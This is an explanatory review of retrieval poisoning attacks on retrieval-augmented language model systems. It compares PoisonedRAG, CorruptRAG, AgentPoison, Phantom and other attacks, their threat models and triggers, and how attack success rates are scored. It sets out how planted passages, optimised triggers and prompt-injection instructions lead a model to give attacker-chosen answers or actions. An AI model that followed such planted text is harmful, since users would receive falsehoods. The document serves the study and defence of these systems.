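# How realistic are retrieval poisoning attacks? Attacker knowledge, access and the measurement of success

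## Retrieval poisoning and the assumptions behind published attacks

Retrieval poisoning is an attack on question-answering systems that search a document collection before they answer. The attacker places false or malicious text in the collection, the search retrieves it, and the language model repeats the falsehood in its answer. The attacker doesn't need to alter the model. Such systems include Bing, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which answers questions about files on a user's own computer. Document collections of this kind include web pages, Wikipedia articles, forum posts and company records, many of which outsiders can write or edit.

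Research on retrieval poisoning has grown quickly since early 2024. For *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 64 attack papers dated up to April 2026, and in 42 of them the attacker begins by tampering with the content of the collection. Several of the best-known papers report success rates above 90%. Each rate depends on the paper's threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and may not hold for an attacker who knows less or can write less to the collection.

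### How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question

These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its prompt.

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The system starts from a corpus, the collection of documents that it can search. Ahead of time it splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. When the question arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and scores every passage against it. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score is

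$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is the $i$-th text in the corpus, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the embeddings (some retrievers use a single encoder for both). Sim is a measure of similarity, usually the dot product of the two lists of numbers or the cosine of the angle between them. Retrievers that compare embeddings go by the name of dense retrievers; sparse ones such as BM25 compare words.

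The retriever keeps only the $k$ passages with the highest scores, the top-k, and $k$ is often 5. The system puts these passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model, called the generator, writes the answer. If one of the five passages comes from an encyclopaedia entry on OpenAI, the generator can take the name "Sam Altman" from it. The generator might also have produced that name from its training alone, so *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the response as drawing on both sources. A false passage has to outweigh both the genuine passages retrieved with it and what the generator learned in training.

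Much of the attack's appeal comes from the small value of $k$. A corpus may contain millions of passages, but the generator receives only five, so an attacker needs to control a share of those five and doesn't need to corrupt a noticeable share of the corpus.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Suppose an attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook" to the question about OpenAI. That question is the target question, "Tim Cook" is the target answer, and any text the attacker plants is a poisoned passage. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage must score high enough to enter the top-k for the target question. The generation condition is that the generator must produce the target answer when it has the passage as context. Zou and colleagues test the generation condition with the passage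 as the only context, because they reason that a passage that misleads the generator by itself is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank near the top because it matches the question so closely, but it supplies no answer. The PoisonedRAG experiments demonstrate this. For comparison, Zou and colleagues ran several cruder attacks, each with five planted passages per question. They measured retrieval by the F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned with the share of poisoned passages that are retrieved. With five passages planted and five retrieved, the two shares are equal, so F1 is the average fraction of the five retrieved passages that are poisoned.

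On Natural Questions, a standard benchmark whose corpus comes from Wikipedia, passages that repeated the question filled every place among the retrieved passages (F1 of 1.0) but produced the target answer for only 3% of questions. Text optimised against a language model, without regard to the retriever, filled none of the places (F1 of 0.0) and succeeded for 2% of questions. Plain disinformation, written to support the target answer but not specially designed for retrieval, filled a little under half of the places and succeeded for 69%. The full attack, designed both to be retrieved and to produce the target answer, filled 96% of the places and succeeded for 97%.

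On HotpotQA, another Wikipedia-based benchmark, whose questions require facts from more than one article, plain disinformation filled 99% of the places and succeeded for every question, one percentage point above the full black-box attack. On MS-MARCO, whose corpus consists of web documents, it filled 36% of the places and succeeded for 57% of the questions. The difficulty of meeting the retrieval condition therefore varies with the question and the collection, and in some cases an attacker can meet it simply by writing a relevant falsehood.

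Two measures follow from the two conditions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the attack counts as successful, under whatever rule a paper uses. Retrieval exposure is the share of questions for which at least one poisoned passage reaches the top-k. If $E$ stands for exposure and $A$ for the target answer, then

$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E).$$

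The last term is usually small but not always zero. The attack whose text the retriever never returned still had a 2% success rate, which must have come from the generator's own mistakes. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) excludes such accidents by definition. Its objective multiplies an indicator for retrieval by an indicator for the answer, so a question counts only when both conditions hold.

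High exposure does not guarantee a high ASR. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents, which are language models that plan and carry out actions, by planting examples in the memory from which the agents retrieve past cases. The paper reports a retrieval success rate of 82% and an end-to-end success rate of 63%, so roughly one in four retrieved attacks failed. The abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which is close to the retrieval figure, and a reader who took it for the share of harmful actions would overestimate the attack.

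F1 is also a poor proxy for exposure, which counts a question once whether one poisoned passage or five reached the generator. This is why plain disinformation on Natural Questions could have an F1 of 0.48 and an ASR of 69%. F1 also depends on how many passages the attacker plants. If an attacker plants a single passage and it is always among the five retrieved, precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33, but exposure is 100%.

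### PoisonedRAG and its 97%

PoisonedRAG, which appeared in February 2024, is the attack against which most later papers compare themselves. Zou and colleagues state the attacker's problem as an optimisation. There are $M$ target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ with target answers $R_1, \dots, R_M$, a clean corpus $\mathcal{D}$, and a set $\Gamma$ of poisoned passages that the attacker may choose freely, up to $N$ per question. The aim is

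$$\max_{\Gamma}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big) = R_i\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the top-k that the retriever returns from the poisoned corpus, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the generator's answer is the target answer and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximise is the ASR itself.

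An exact solution would require the whole corpus and the parameters of both models. Zou and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has neither the corpus nor any access to the generator, and use the two conditions as a practical substitute. Each poisoned passage has one part for retrieval and one for generation. A separate language model writes the generation part, which is about 30 words long. On Natural Questions, it needed fewer than two attempts per passage on average.

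The threat model includes two levels of access to the retriever, the only component for which access varies. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, as would be the case if the system used a public model, and can tune the text to raise its similarity score. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, but knows the exact wording of the target question in advance and builds the passage around it. A summary that calls the attack "black-box" can obscure this assumption, because the term only conveys that the attacker cannot see inside the system.

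The headline result is an ASR of 97% in the black-box setting on Natural Questions, with five poisoned passages per target question added to a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts. The retriever was Contriever, a publicly available dense retriever, and the generator was Google's PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues drew 100 factual questions at random, ten in each of ten rounds, and had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each. The 50 poisoned texts in each round amounted to less than one in 50,000 of the corpus. They still made up, on average, 4.8 of the five passages retrieved for each target question, so the generator mostly saw only the attacker's evidence.

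Across eight generators, including PaLM 2, the black-box attack succeeded 88% to 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 93% to 99% on HotpotQA and 89% to 96% on MS-MARCO. White-box access to the retriever did not raise the 97% success rate for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues report that without any attack the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so for up to 30% of them the attack replaced one wrong answer with another.

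These results come from systems of 2023 and early 2024. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2, so nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly. The 97% is best read as a historical measurement. The experiment showed that a few poisoned passages in a corpus of millions could control the answer to a question the attacker knew in advance, with the generators of that time and almost no unpoisoned passages in the prompt.

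### The parts of a threat model

PoisonedRAG's setting fixes at least six separate matters, and later papers vary each of them.

An attacker may know the exact wording of the question, only its topic (for example, a set of typical questions about a political issue), or nothing about it. Xu and colleagues sorted their 64 attack papers, which include attempts to extract private documents as well as poisoning, by a related criterion: in 33 the attacker aims at a fixed target known beforehand, and in 31 at an aggregate effect over questions or records not known in advance. Knowledge of the correct answer is a separate assumption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make it for their attack CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reasoning that an attacker can ask the system the question beforehand and read the answer.

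An attacker may have the retriever's parameters, permission to query it and read scores or embeddings, or neither. The term "black-box" covers more than one of these levels of access. Arzanipour and colleagues let their black-box adversary query the whole system and observe its output, but Zou and colleagues do not.

Nearly every paper assumes the attacker has some ability to add text to the corpus, and supports this by observing that anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page. Papers differ much more on the poison budget, which is the number of passages the attacker may place. Zhang and colleagues argue in the CorruptRAG paper that allowing five passages per question is unrealistic. They examined 50 Natural Questions items and found that for most of them fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant to the answer, so five poisoned passages will normally outnumber the relevant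 ones. CorruptRAG is limited to one passage per question, as is *ToxicRAG* (2026), which tests its attack on three question-answering datasets, four generators and four dense retrievers.

A threat model depends on both whether the attacker knows what the corpus contains and how much honest text the corpus holds that is relevant to the target question. Lists of the attacker's assumptions normally include only knowledge of the contents. The amount of honest text is a property of the test, and attack papers seldom present it as an assumption, although the HotpotQA and MS-MARCO figures for plain disinformation differ by 43 points.

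Readers can also easily overlook which system an attack targets. PoisonedRAG's default target retrieves once, keeps five passages and answers a single question. AgentPoison targets agents for driving, question answering and health records. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) tested seven generators and ChatRTX (then called Chat with RTX), a production system whose design they did not know.

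Finally, a paper must define success. The attacker may want one specific wrong answer, a refusal, a hostile tone or a harmful action, and some of these are harder to obtain than others. Some definitions require only exposure to poisoned text. For example, the formal definition of poisoning in Arzanipour and colleagues is satisfied as soon as the retriever returns a poisoned document. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that most attacks on dense retrievers ignored the generation that follows, and that their effect on the final answer is unclear.

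### RAG Security Bench

Because so much varies between papers, their success rates cannot be used to rank attacks. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to remove some of this variation by running many attacks on one system. Their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks and 7 defences. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a chosen wrong answer, three to make the system refuse particular questions, and three to make it refuse whenever a trigger phrase appears. The defences range from paraphrasing the user's question to filtering suspicious passages.

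Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on five question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ) and ten expanded versions, two for each dataset, to which they added medium or large quantities of further text containing the correct answers. Each of the three attack categories has its own set of 100 target questions. They kept only questions for which the unattacked system does not already give the attacker's answer, which removes the accidental successes mentioned above. By default, the system uses Contriever to retrieve five passages by cosine similarity and GPT-4o-mini to generate answers. GPT-4o-mini also judges the answers. The published figures are averages over five runs.

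On the original Natural Questions corpus, black-box PoisonedRAG had an attack success rate of 62% in this benchmark, compared with 97% in the original paper. Its F1 was 0.96 in both, so just as many of the retrieved passages were poisoned, and the 35-point drop occurred after retrieval. Zhang and colleagues think the change of generator is the likely cause, though the questions and the method of judging answers had also changed.

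The comparison with simple prompt injection is more surprising. In that attack, the planted passage contains an instruction to give the target answer, rather than a false account of the facts. Zou and colleagues found prompt injection much weaker than PoisonedRAG, at 62% against 97%. In RAG Security Bench the order reverses, with 94% for black-box prompt injection and 62% for PoisonedRAG. The test system can therefore affect how an attack ranks against others, as well as its absolute score.

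Testing attacks on a common system does not preserve every assumption of the original papers either. In the benchmark, CorruptRAG's first variant has an F1 of 0.86 on Natural Questions. One passage among five cannot produce an F1 above 0.33, so if the benchmark computes F1 in the usual way, it must have allowed CorruptRAG several passages per question. The 89% ASR reported for that variant would then not be a result for the single-passage attack. The benchmark and CorruptRAG also share five authors, which is relevant when CorruptRAG performs well, though it is no reason to distrust the numbers.

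### Ten attacks compared

The table below lists what each of ten attacks requires. It combines the comparison tables in RAG Security Bench and MIRAGE with the original papers on PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, MIRAGE, Phantom and AgentPoison. The entries for GARAG, LIAR, DIGA and corpus poisoning rest mainly on descriptions in the MIRAGE paper by Chen and colleagues. A dash marks a budget that the comparison tables leave out.

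| Attack | Knowledge of the user's question | Access to the retriever | Poisoned text | Knowledge of the corpus | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Exact wording | None, or parameters | Five passages per question | None | Chosen wrong answer |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | Exact wording and correct answer | None | One passage per question | None | Chosen wrong answer |
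| GARAG | Exact wording | Outputs for the attacker's queries | Small changes to a given document | None | Misleading answer |
| Corpus poisoning | Topic | Parameters | Several documents | None | Retrieval only |
| LIAR | None | Parameters | — | Other documents in the corpus | Misleading answer or refusal |
| DIGA | Topic | None | Several documents | None | Misleading answer |
| MIRAGE, Chen and colleagues | None | None | One document | None, but starts from a public source document | False version of chosen facts |
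| BadRAG | Topic words that serve as triggers | Parameters | — | None | Refusal, in the benchmark's version |
| Phantom, Chaudhari and colleagues | A name or brand that serves as trigger | Parameters, later relaxed | One document | None | Refusal, biased or harmful output, disclosure of passages |
| AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues | An optimised trigger inside the question | Parameters | Under 0.1% of the database | Partial access | Chosen action by an agent |

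No attack in the table makes the weakest assumption in every column without relying on something else instead. MIRAGE comes closest. It needs neither access to the system nor advance knowledge of the questions, and relies instead on questions that a language model generates from a source document. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG don't need the retriever because they have the question. LIAR doesn't need the question, but it needs the retriever's parameters and knowledge of other documents in the corpus. These trade-offs are the main reason a single label such as "practical" or "black-box" is a poor guide to how much knowledge and access an attacker needs.

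The comparison tables do not always match the original papers. For AgentPoison, the MIRAGE table lists no knowledge of the corpus, while the RAG Security Bench table lists knowledge of it. The original paper supports RAG Security Bench, because the attacker in the paper has partial access to the database and uses the embeddings of existing entries to search for a trigger. For Phantom, RAG Security Bench lists no access to the generator, but Chaudhari and colleagues begin with an attacker who can compute gradients through both the retriever and the generator. They then transfer the attack to models such as GPT-4, whose parameters they did not have. The benchmark's entry follows its own uniform threat model more closely than the paper's.

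### Why a trigger is a separate assumption

Unlike the other attacks in the table, the last three (BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison) plant text that the retriever should return only when the user's question contains a particular trigger. Such an attack can affect any question that contains the trigger, whatever the rest of the wording, and it leaves ordinary use undisturbed. But its success also depends on something outside the corpus, because the trigger has to appear in a user's question.

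In AgentPoison, the trigger is a sequence of tokens that the attacker finds by optimisation. It moves any question that contains it into a separate region of the embedding space, where the planted entries lie. The attacker tries to maximise the probability of the harmful action when the trigger is in the question. AgentPoison also optimises the trigger to read coherently in context, but a user has no reason to type that exact sequence, so somebody must insert it at the moment of use. Write access to a corpus does not make this possible. An attacker who can insert the trigger can already alter what the system receives from its users, which is a serious compromise in itself. MIRAGE calls this requirement query tampering and judges it rarely feasible in open-domain settings. RAG Security Bench excludes it from its threat model because it considers changing users' queries a jailbreak, not data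 poisoning. It still includes AgentPoison, and measures it on questions that already contain the trigger.

Phantom, by Chaudhari and colleagues, avoids the difficulty by choosing triggers that users will write anyway, such as "LeBron James" or the name of a company. The attacker needs no control over the question, only a reasonable expectation that people will ask about the person or brand. BadRAG belongs with Phantom here, although the MIRAGE table classes it with AgentPoison as an attack that requires query tampering. According to *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, BadRAG collects words that naturally go with a topic, for example "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life" for the topic "Republican". A user interested in American politics will type such words unprompted. Attackers who use natural triggers therefore need to know what topics users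 will ask about, and in that respect they need less knowledge than PoisonedRAG, which requires the exact question.

For both kinds of trigger, the published ASR is measured only on questions that contain the trigger. If a fraction $p$ of all questions contains it, the attack changes about $p \times \mathrm{ASR}$ of the system's answers. For a brand name that occurs in one question in a thousand, an ASR of 90% means 0.09% of all answers change, though these are the answers the attacker cares about. For an optimised string, $p$ is practically zero until the attacker finds a way to insert the string into users' questions.

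Natural triggers also have a disadvantage, because the attacker can't choose where a common word falls in the embedding space. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a passage that only repeated the trigger never reached the top-k, so they had to optimise the text against the retriever. In RAG Security Bench, on Natural Questions, AgentPoison, whose trigger no user would type, reached an ASR of 99%, while BadRAG reached 35% and Phantom 0%. Phantom's F1 was also zero, so the failure occurred at retrieval. Zhang and colleagues state that they reproduced BadRAG and Phantom faithfully and that both performed worse than originally reported. One benchmark is not enough to settle how well natural triggers work.

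## How attack success is counted

An attack success rate is the number of answers counted as successes divided by the number of questions included. Papers differ in what counts as a success and which questions are included, so two attacks with the same published rate may have done quite different amounts of damage.

### Rules for deciding that an attack succeeded

Suppose again that an attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI. The loosest rule counts a success as soon as the retriever returns a poisoned passage, whatever the generator then writes. Substring matching counts a success if the target answer appears anywhere in the output. Zou and colleagues scored PoisonedRAG in this way, and several later papers follow them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, require in addition that the output does not contain the correct answer. For a question $q$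 with correct answer $y_q$, target answer $y_q^\star$ and output $\hat{y}_q$, their rule is

$$S_q = M(y_q^\star, \hat{y}_q)\,\big[1 - M(y_q, \hat{y}_q)\big]$$

where $M(a, s)$ equals 1 if the text $a$ occurs in the text $s$, after minor normalisation, and 0 otherwise. An output that contains both answers therefore counts as a failed attack.

Another rule is endorsement, which requires the output to present the target answer as true. A text search can't detect this, so researchers use human readers or a second language model, known as an LLM judge.

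The table applies three of these rules to six possible outputs. If the retriever had returned a poisoned passage, the retrieval rule would count all six as successes.

| Output | Substring matching | Target present, correct answer absent | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tim Cook." | Success | Success | Success |
| "Tim Cook, who took over from Sam Altman." | Success | Failure | Success |
| "One page names Tim Cook, but I cannot confirm this." | Success | Success | Failure |
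| "Some pages name Tim Cook, but the CEO is Sam Altman." | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "Apple's chief executive now runs OpenAI too." | Failure | Failure | Success |
| "I do not know." | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Unlike substring matching, the rule in *Divide and Doubt* does not count an attack as successful when the output mentions the false answer and corrects it. It still wrongly counts outputs that mention the false answer but decline to confirm it. It also introduces a new error, because it misses outputs that assert the false answer but also name the correct one.

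A scoring rule can also influence the design of an attack. Chen and colleagues plant five passages for each question, one of which casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. They do not allow the correct answer to appear in that passage, partly to keep it from leaking into the output. CorruptRAG's passages, by contrast, name the correct answer and call it outdated. If a generator repeated such a passage in full, the attack would count as a success under substring matching but a failure under the stricter rule.

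Chen and colleagues separately report the share of planted passages that reach the top-k. Like F1, this share can be lower than the success rate. When they replaced Contriever with DPR, another dense retriever, 52% of the planted passages for HotpotQA questions reached the top five, but the attack succeeded for 73% to 74% of questions with the three undefended generators.

### Errors of substring matching

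In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of substring matching with a yes-or-no question. If the target answer is "no" and the system replies "I do not know", a substring search finds "no" in both "not" and "know" and counts the attack as successful, even though the system declined to answer. Matching whole words would prevent this error. Chen and colleagues avoid it by leaving out yes-or-no questions.

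Zhang and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by scoring six attacks on MS-MARCO with substring matching, with an LLM judge and by hand. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and the generator. CorruptRAG-AS inserts the answers into a fixed template, and CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the filled template as ordinary prose.

| Attack, one passage per question | Substring matching | LLM judge | Human |
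|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 49% | 59% | 58% |
| Prompt injection | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Corpus poisoning | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 93% | 96% | 96% |

Substring matching undercounts the success of five of the six attacks, the opposite of the error in the example. It overcounts only prompt injection, by one point. Paraphrase is a likely reason for the undercounting. If the target is "Riverside County" and the output contains only "Riverside", the attack has worked but the strings don't match.

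Substring matching also undercounts some attacks more than others. It lowers the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG by 15 points and that of CorruptRAG-AK by three, so CorruptRAG-AK leads by 35 points under substring matching and by 23 under human scoring. Prompt injection is hardly undercounted, possibly because it dictates the exact words of the answer.

The LLM judge came within one point of the human score for five attacks and within four points for the sixth. Its instructions were to ignore whether either answer was correct and decide only whether the response contained the target answer. This catches paraphrases, but an output that mentions the target answer and then rejects it could still count as a success. LLM judges can therefore apply different scoring rules, and their instructions matter as much as the model.

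### The four-condition protocol

Responses that mention the attacker's answer without endorsing it become a serious problem for counting attack success once a defence is in place, because some defences make the generator discuss the conflict between passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) examined this with PoisonedRAG passages on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Contriever retrieved five passages, and the main generator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

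For every question they saved four answers, which differ only in whether the corpus contains poison and whether the defence is on. Let $T_{sd} = 1$ if an answer is target-positive under the chosen scoring rule, where $s$ is $c$ for clean or $p$ for poisoned retrieval, and $d$ is 0 without the defence or 1 with it. Let $r_{sd}$ be the share of questions with $T_{sd} = 1$. Prevention $P$ and introduction $J$ are then

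$$P = \Pr(T_{p0}=1,\ T_{p1}=0), \qquad J = \Pr(T_{p0}=0,\ T_{p1}=1).$$

$P$ is the share of questions for which the defence removes the target answer, and $J$ the share for which the target answer appears only with the defence on. Questions with the same label in both conditions cancel out, so the net reduction is

$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}.$$

The clean answers supply two further quantities:

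$$H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}, \qquad \Gamma = (r_{p0} - r_{c0}) - (r_{p1} - r_{c1}) = N + H.$$

$H$ is the change in target answers that the defence causes when there is no poison, and it is positive when they increase. $\Gamma$ measures how much the defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean retrieval. It can be misleading, because a defence can narrow that gap by making the clean answers worse.

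Dahal and Xiong object that ASR shows only the prevented attacks. This is true of papers that report the share of successful attacks a defence blocks, $P / r_{p0}$. The objection is weaker against papers that report ASR over all questions with and without the defence, because the difference between the two rates is $N$, which already includes introduced failures. These papers still do not report how many failures the defence prevented and how many it introduced, or how it affected the clean answers.

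### TrustRAG under two scoring rules

Dahal and Xiong tested three defences that process the retrieved passages before answering. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages, then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. KeywordAgg, from a system called RobustRAG, draws an answer from each passage separately and combines the keywords. The third defence, a control, only adds an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The study used adapted versions of the released code for TrustRAG and KeywordAgg, so the results may not hold for the original systems.

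On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question, substring matching found the target answer in 60 of 100 outputs without a defence and in 60 of 100 with TrustRAG. The defence removed the target from 20 outputs and added it to 20 others. A paper that reported only blocked attacks would have credited TrustRAG with stopping a third of the attacks that succeeded without it. $N$ was zero, but $\Gamma$ was 12 points, which could be mistaken for protection. All 12 points came from clean questions, where the number of outputs containing the target rose from 17 to 29.

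Dahal and Xiong then had an LLM judge, again GPT-4o-mini, decide whether the same saved outputs endorsed the target. The judge could also answer "uncertain". The table gives the counts out of 100 with one poisoned passage per question.

| Dataset and measure | No defence | KeywordAgg | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, target string present | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, endorsed | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
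| HotpotQA, uncertain | 9 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Natural Questions, target string present | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| Natural Questions, endorsed | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Natural Questions, uncertain | 11 | 13 | 13 | 11 |

When attack success is counted by endorsement instead of substring matching, TrustRAG goes from useless to the best of the three defences on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, it overtakes KeywordAgg, which had been slightly ahead.

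There are enough uncertain labels to matter, but they do not overturn the result. If every uncertain TrustRAG output on HotpotQA endorsed the target, and no uncertain undefended output did, TrustRAG would be at 21, against 35 with no defense. Under the same worst-case assumption on Natural Questions, TrustRAG would be at 18 and KeywordAgg at 20. For KeywordAgg on HotpotQA, however, there are too many uncertain labels to tell whether the defense helped or harmed.

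Dahal and Xiong also read all 40 HotpotQA cases in which TrustRAG changed the substring label. They confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks it appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, the output named the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. These were scoring errors, which weakens their finding that defences introduce new failures. The cautious prompt is better evidence that a defence can do harm, because it raised both the substring and endorsement counts on both datasets. The rise in endorsements remains even if all the uncertain labels are counted in the prompt's favour.

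The hand check covers only outputs whose label changed. Many undefended outputs also mention the target string without endorsing it. At most 44 undefended outputs were labeled "yes" or "uncertain" by the judge, so by those labels at least 16 of the 60 that contain the string did not endorse it. With TrustRAG, the figure is at least 39 of 60. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions, and a long discussion of conflicting evidence will often mention the false claim.

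The amount of text that a program saves can change the attack success score. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of each KeywordAgg response. On HotpotQA, this gave 23 target-positive outputs with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. After they recovered the full responses, the counts rose to 60 and 91.

### How reliable the judge was

To check the judge, Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 outputs by hand without seeing which model, defence or condition had produced them. Five had no defined target. The judge's label matched the human label on 64 of the other 95 (67%), counting "uncertain" as a disagreement. Among the 69 outputs that the judge labelled definitively, 93% matched. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74 on those 69. It is lower than the raw agreement because most labels were in the same category, which makes chance agreement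 more likely.

The audit's use is limited because the authors supplied the human labels themselves and deliberately included many difficult cases, such as outputs whose label had changed and outputs that the judge had found uncertain. The 67% is therefore probably too low for ordinary outputs, and finding the true rate would require a random sample.

The judge was much less reliable on whether an answer was correct. It agreed with the human label on 50 of 68 definite answers, with a kappa of 0.40. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it returned "uncertain" for 147 of TrustRAG's answers, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. TrustRAG's low endorsement count therefore shows only that it seldom asserts the attacker's answer, and it is still unknown whether it gives users the correct one instead.

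### Where the scoring rule makes little difference

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) found that the choice of rule hardly mattered. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, they propose a defence that prevents the generator from relating the words of one retrieved document to those of another. They scored answers by checking for the target string, then repeated the evaluation with an LLM judge. The pattern was the same under both rules, although in most cases the defence's advantage over ordinary attention was larger under the judge.

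In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found broad agreement between substring matching and human readers. Their substring test counts an output as a success if it contains the target answer or one of a list of paraphrases. On MS-MARCO, both methods gave a success rate of 80%. On HotpotQA, substring matching gave 86% and human readers 88%, and on Natural Questions they gave 92% and 87%. One of three LLM judges matched the human score on Natural Questions, while the other two were five and six points above it.

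These findings are compatible with those of Dahal and Xiong. The InceptionRAG generator had to reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, within 100 tokens (short units of text), which left little room to discuss a claim without asserting it. The cause is probably different in the sparse-attention study. That defence changes how the model processes the documents without adding a stage for debating them, so the style of the answers may be similar with and without it. Any error in substring matching would then affect both conditions about equally and largely cancel out in the comparison. The error does not cancel out with TrustRAG, because TrustRAG changes the style of the answers. Substring scores are therefore least reliable for comparing systems when one writes longer or more guarded answers than the other.

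### Questions the system already gets wrong

An attack can receive credit for a wrong answer that the system would have given anyway. Of Dahal and Xiong's 100 HotpotQA questions, 17 produced a target-positive output on the clean corpus. With one poisoned passage there were 60, of which 46 were new. There are at least three defensible ways to report this:

- 60%, if all questions and all target-positive outputs count;
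- 46%, if only new target-positive outputs count, still out of 100;
- 55%, if the 17 questions are left out altogether, which gives 46 out of 83.

RAG Security Bench uses the third method. The choice of method matters less on Natural Questions, because only two questions got the target answer before poisoning. This baseline also depends on the generator. On the same HotpotQA questions, it was 8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 19% for Mistral-7B.

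To test whether the poisoned passages caused the new target answers, Dahal and Xiong removed those passages from the prompt, retrieved no replacements, and generated the answers again. The target disappeared in 45 of the 46 cases, which is good evidence that the poisoned passages caused it.

The same controls greatly reduce the success count for attacks that are supposed to work by combining documents. Dahal and Xiong built 311 HotpotQA tests in which a planted passage should mislead the generator only together with a genuine one. The target appeared in 27 outputs. It was new in 23 of those, and required both the planted and the genuine passage, as intended, in only 7.

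Attack success could also be counted only on the questions that the system answers correctly before the attack. This would change PoisonedRAG's 97% little. Without the attack, the system answered 70 of the 100 questions correctly. The attack failed on only three of the 100, so it succeeded on between 67 and 70 of those 70, a rate between 96% and 100%. However high the ASR is, the attack cannot lower accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

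Some tests also exclude questions for which retrieval fails. In their main experiments, Dekel and colleagues place the poisoned documents directly among the retrieved ones to study the generator alone. Their main ASR is therefore the probability of success given exposure, $P(A \mid E)$, which is higher than the success rate for an attacker who must first get past the retriever. They also ran tests with the poisoned documents in the corpus, where retrieval can fail, and the defence helped there too.

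### The choice of target answers

Researchers usually let a language model choose the false answer. In the CorruptRAG experiments, GPT-4o-mini produced a random wrong answer to each question, for example that the centre of heredity in a cell is the mitochondrion, or that Yucaipa, California, is in Riverside County. Chen and colleagues required the false answer to be of the same type as the correct one, and fixed the false answer to each question before building any attack.

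A real attacker wants the system to repeat a particular falsehood, which may be much harder to achieve than a wrong answer that names a neighbouring county. An average success rate over convenient targets is weak evidence about a claim that contradicts something the generator knows well. Plausible targets also raise the baseline, because the system may give a plausible wrong answer without being attacked. In one example from Dahal and Xiong's audit, the question is who sings lead for the band Staind, and the target answer is another member of the band. Changing the targets could therefore change both the ASR and the number of accidental successes, even if the attack stayed the same.

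### Bypass rates

Papers on attacks that evade defences sometimes also report a bypass rate. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang and colleagues test each defence only on the attacks that succeeded without it, and the bypass rate is the percentage of those that still succeed. In Dahal and Xiong's notation, it equals $1 - P/r_{p0}$. It cannot include introduced failures, because the defence is not run on the questions where they would occur.

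An attack that rarely works can have a high bypass rate, because the rate is the share of its undefended successes that survive the defence. On MS-MARCO with the RAGDefender defence, the older attack HijackRAG has a bypass rate of 61%, compared with 52% for InceptionRAG, but its success rate under the defence is only 25%, compared with 42%. HijackRAG appears better at evasion only because its undefended success rate is 41%, about half of InceptionRAG's 83%.

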